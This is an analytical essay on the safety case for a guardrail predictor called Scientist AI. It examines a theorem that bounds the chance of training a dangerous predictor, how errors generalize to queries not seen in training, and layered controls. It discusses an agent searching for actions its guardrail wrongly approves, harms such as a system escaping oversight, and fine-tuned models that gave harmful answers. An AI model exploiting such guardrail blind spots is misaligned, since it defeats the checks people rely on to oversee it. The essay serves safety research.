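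Rare failures also become more common when someone looks for them. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Such a search shifts the distribution $\lambda$ towards the predictor's errors, and $M$ can become very large. The formal safety case excludes hostile queries.

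Bengio's answer in the interview is to have the system estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This could catch many mistakes. However, the network also has to estimate the probability that a claim such as "the posterior for this harm is below 5 percent" is true. If it never trained on anything like the original question, it may not have trained on anything like this claim either.

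### Generalization as an optimization question

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that its setting turns the usual problem of generalization from training to deployment into "an optimization question". This is right about one part of the problem, which is getting the predictor close to its target. An ordinary forecaster learns from a sample of the world, and its users judge it by what happens next. Here the target is the posterior given a fixed dataset, and the safety theorem measures harm by that same posterior, so more computation can bring the predictor closer to its target without new data. The paper leaves open whether the posterior itself reflects the real hazards.

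The other part of the problem is generalization from the training queries to the rest. Suppose the family has $10^{34}$ sensible queries and a training run computes the loss on $10^{15}$ of them. The run then scores only one answer in $10^{19}$, and the rest depend on what the network learned from other queries. Engineers can only minimize the average of $J$ over a sample, so the result depends on generalization as well as optimization. It would depend on optimization alone if they could minimize $J$ exactly.

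The accuracy argument relies on this. The team expects the structure of language to let the predictor handle queries it never saw in training. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) likewise said that training need not include every property of the world, because a network that has learned about some properties in words can generalize to others. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said he could not completely rule out that the network's hypotheses would drift away from the meaning of the words that express them, and he proposed tests for this.

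Most of the training data record that somebody said something, without establishing that it is true. The design widens coverage by requiring the network to give a probability that each of these claims is true, and by adjusting that probability during training according to how well it helps explain the data. For example, if a passenger once wrote that the ferry never sails in hail, the network gets some training on whether this is so, even though the weather station has no record of hail. The network gets no such training on claims that nobody has made.

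The other part is the *Explainer*, a network that proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to judge. For the ferry in hail, it might propose that visibility will be poor. Suppose the predictor has learned that hail brings poor visibility 90 percent of the time, and that the ferry is punctual on 40 percent of days with poor visibility and 95 percent of other days. Averaging gives

$$0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.95=0.455.$$

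This replaces one unfamiliar query with three familiar ones. The answer is correct only if hail affects the ferry through visibility alone. If hail also damages the deck, the calculation requires the probability that the ferry sails in hail with good visibility, and that query is as unfamiliar as the original.

### A theorem for imperfect predictors

The safety theorem, Theorem 5.26, holds even if the predictor has not reached the posterior. It concerns an event $H$ that designers have marked as harmful, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if the log-odds of $H$ when the system uses it behind the guardrail exceed the log-odds when the system always withholds its answers by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. Both log-odds are calculated under the posterior.

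Even a perfect predictor can fail this test. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and each raises the log-odds of harm by 0.009, just under a threshold of 0.01. If the increases add up, the odds of harm rise by a factor of about 8,100. The team therefore assumes separately that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail.

Training involves chance, so one can speak of the probability of ending up with a given kind of predictor. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of predictors before training and $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ steps, and let $D$ be the set of dangerous predictors. Divide the possible values of the loss into *loss bands* of equal width, so that one band might contain every predictor with a loss between 0.04 and 0.05. The theorem uses two quantities:

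- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under $\nu_0$, where the fraction is among predictors in that band.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction, so that $\nu_t(D|B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(D|B)$ for every band $B$ and every step $t$.

The paper also requires that training never reach a set of predictors that had probability zero at the start. The bound then follows from adding up the bands:

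$$\nu_t(D)=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(D|B)\le\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(D|B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities $\nu_t(B)$ sum to 1. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

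The proof does not use the posterior or the coverage requirement. Its result holds for any training process with a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$. But if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a billion in this example, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The case for safety therefore depends on how small the two quantities are, and the team acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly.

### Ten thousand mistakes with one cause

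The team argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio made an earlier version of this argument in his 2025 talk, using the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability $0.01^{100}=10^{-200}$. He concluded that predictors that can steer the world towards a goal occupy a tiny part of the space of predictors.

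Example 5.31 in the 2026 paper applies this to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. A chatbot that gradually makes 100 healthy users seriously ill might need the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. Suppose that for each reply, 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band would make the mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be

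$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

But if each mistake has a 1 percent rate, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01. If the same 1 percent of predictors make every mistake, the fraction is 0.01. If one predictor in a million has a flaw that produces all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction is at least $10^{-6}$, which is $10^{19{,}994}$ times larger than the independent estimate. Similarly, a Go program does not choose its 100 moves independently, since a single way of evaluating positions can produce them all.

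Such a flaw can come from one omission rather than 10,000 coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail uses the paper's rule and compares the log-odds of harm if the chatbot sends a reply with the log-odds if it doesn't. A predictor that ignores whether the reply is sent gives the same probability in both cases. The difference is zero, so the guardrail approves every reply, including the one with the harmful plan.

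An untrained network that answers about 50 percent to everything would have nearly the same effect, as long as the small random differences between its answers stay below the threshold. If the chatbot is harmful enough, most predictors in the band where training starts could then be dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$, the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, would be close to 1, and the theorem would give no useful bound. A finer version in the paper's appendix weights each band by the chance that the trained predictor is in it, which avoids this problem once training has left the initial band. Designers could also block any reply whose predicted probability of harm exceeds, say, 5 percent. The untrained network would then block everything, and the appendix's claim that starting near 50 percent favours safety would be correct.

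The coverage requirement is useful against broad flaws of this kind. Suppose the posterior gives harm a probability of 30 percent on every safety query and the predictor gives 1 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.78 nats, so with $\tau=0.1$ the mistake adds at least 0.078 nats to the average log loss, and training would quickly correct it. If the flaw affects only conversations that make up one millionth of the safety weight, perhaps those about a newly approved drug, it adds about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. If many users then start taking the drug, all 10,000 harmful replies could occur in those conversations.

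The paper describes a dangerous predictor's coordinated errors as "high-loss" behaviour. Whether the loss is high depends on how often training samples the queries where those errors occur, and the number of errors is a poor guide to the loss.

### The flat directions

The appendix of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses geometry to support the rarity argument. In high dimensions, errors hardly ever concentrate in a small set of directions chosen in advance. Suppose there are a million queries with equal weight, and 10,000 of them matter for some harm. All the predictors with a given squared-error loss lie on a sphere around the posterior, in a space with one dimension per query. If predictors are spread evenly over the sphere, those 10,000 queries account for 1 percent of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the probability that they account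 for 2 percent or more is below $10^{-849}$.

That calculation changes when the weights are unequal. With squared error the loss is

$$J(q)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,\big(q(x)-p(x)\big)^2,$$

so the sphere stretches into an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions of the rarest queries. If each of $d$ queries contributes equally to the loss on average, the typical error on query $x$ is

$$|q(x)-p(x)|\approx\sqrt{\frac{J}{d\,\pi(x)}}.$$

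With $J=0.0001$, a query of average weight has a typical error of 0.01. For a query with one ten-thousandth of the average weight, the formula gives an error of 1, which is the largest possible, so the loss band no longer limits the answer.

Changing a predictor's answer to an unsampled query does not change its loss, unless the loss on some other query depends on that answer. Suppose the initial distribution draws the answers that don't affect the loss independently of the rest. A predictor's loss then gives no information about those answers. If 5% of untrained predictors have a dangerous set of them, so do 5% of the predictors in every loss band, and 5% of those with zero loss.

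Remark B.4 describes this possibility in general terms. Harmful errors may line up with "flat, high-volume directions of the loss landscape", in which case dangerous predictors can be much more common than the sphere suggests. Changes to the answers on unsampled queries are such directions. Requirement 3.34 excludes perfectly flat directions but permits ones arbitrarily close to flat. In an actual run, which minimizes the loss on a sample, the directions for queries missing from the sample are flat again, except for the effect of training on other queries.

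### The team's replies

The team says explicitly that the theorem does not assume independence. The 1 percent in the chatbot example is only illustrative, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of mistakes, whatever their cause. The example of a shared flaw therefore does not undermine the theorem. But without independence, $10^{-20{,}000}$ is no longer an estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$, and the paper does not give another.

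A further reply is that nothing in training favours harm. The paper forbids any training signal that depends on how the predictor's answers affect the world, a condition it calls *consequence invariance*. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. If training never rewards a predictor for such outcomes, it has no incentive to bring them about. This removes an important reason to expect errors to be biased in a harmful direction.

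Harm could still line up by accident with ordinary features of training. When researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, the loss never rewarded harmful answers to unrelated questions, yet some models gave them. The comparison is imperfect because the Scientist AI predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, and its training would treat harmful text as something somebody wrote, not something to imitate. The team accepts that such an accidental match is possible and proposes a test for it. Researchers would compare predictors with similar losses and check whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimizer predict which ones have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous property. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large.

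The team also argues that queries constrain one another. Training would penalize answers that conflict with paraphrases, implications or the Explainer's intermediate steps, so a predictor could not give a false answer about one harm without changing many other answers. This is a good argument against isolated errors, but coherence usually narrows an answer to an interval rather than to a single value.

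Against a shared false belief it is weaker. Let $T$ be a theory that the posterior considers possible, and take a predictor that answers every query with

$$q(x)=p(x\,|\,\text{not }T).$$

These are the probabilities of someone who is certain that $T$ is false. They obey the rules of probability, so a penalty that only measures incoherence cannot detect the mistake. In the hail example, a predictor that leaves out the theory that the ferry never sails in hail would answer 90 percent instead of 80, and its other answers would be consistent with 90.

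Once a person or the Explainer has proposed $T$, a single training query about it would reveal the mistake, and correcting that answer could improve the answers to every harm query that depends on $T$. Designers might therefore get more from the safety weight $\tau$ by putting it on theories shared by many kinds of harm than by spreading it evenly over individual harm queries.

### Published responses

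A LessWrong reader argued in response to the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that even a system with no hidden goals can develop something equivalent to persistent goals wherever its model of the world differs from reality. A predictor that leaves out $T$ is an example, since its errors all push decisions in the same direction. Under the 2026 theorem, this predictor would count as dangerous if the resulting harm were large enough, whatever the reason for the errors. The theorem gives no separate reason to think such predictors are rare.

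Other responses concern the broader programme. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the earlier proposal does not adequately address what would happen if it succeeded. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as on paper. Bengio told him that the mathematics gives sufficient conditions for a "vanishingly small probability" of the system doing something bad of its own accord, and that people could examine those conditions once the paper was out.

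*AI Safety* (2026), a September paper on assurance for whole AI systems, treats Scientist AI as one component among several. When an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the risks and the surrounding system would compare them with fixed limits. Other controls, partly independent of the predictor, would also check the action. These controls would help with unsampled queries if they fail for different reasons than the predictor does. Running the patch on an isolated copy of the system can reveal a fault that the predictor never trained on. A second network trained on the same queries may well miss the same fault.

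Direct evidence about $R_{\text{shell}}$ requires a working predictor, and in late November 2026 LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development. The safety case proposes that, once it is built, researchers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search could miss the same unusual queries that training missed.
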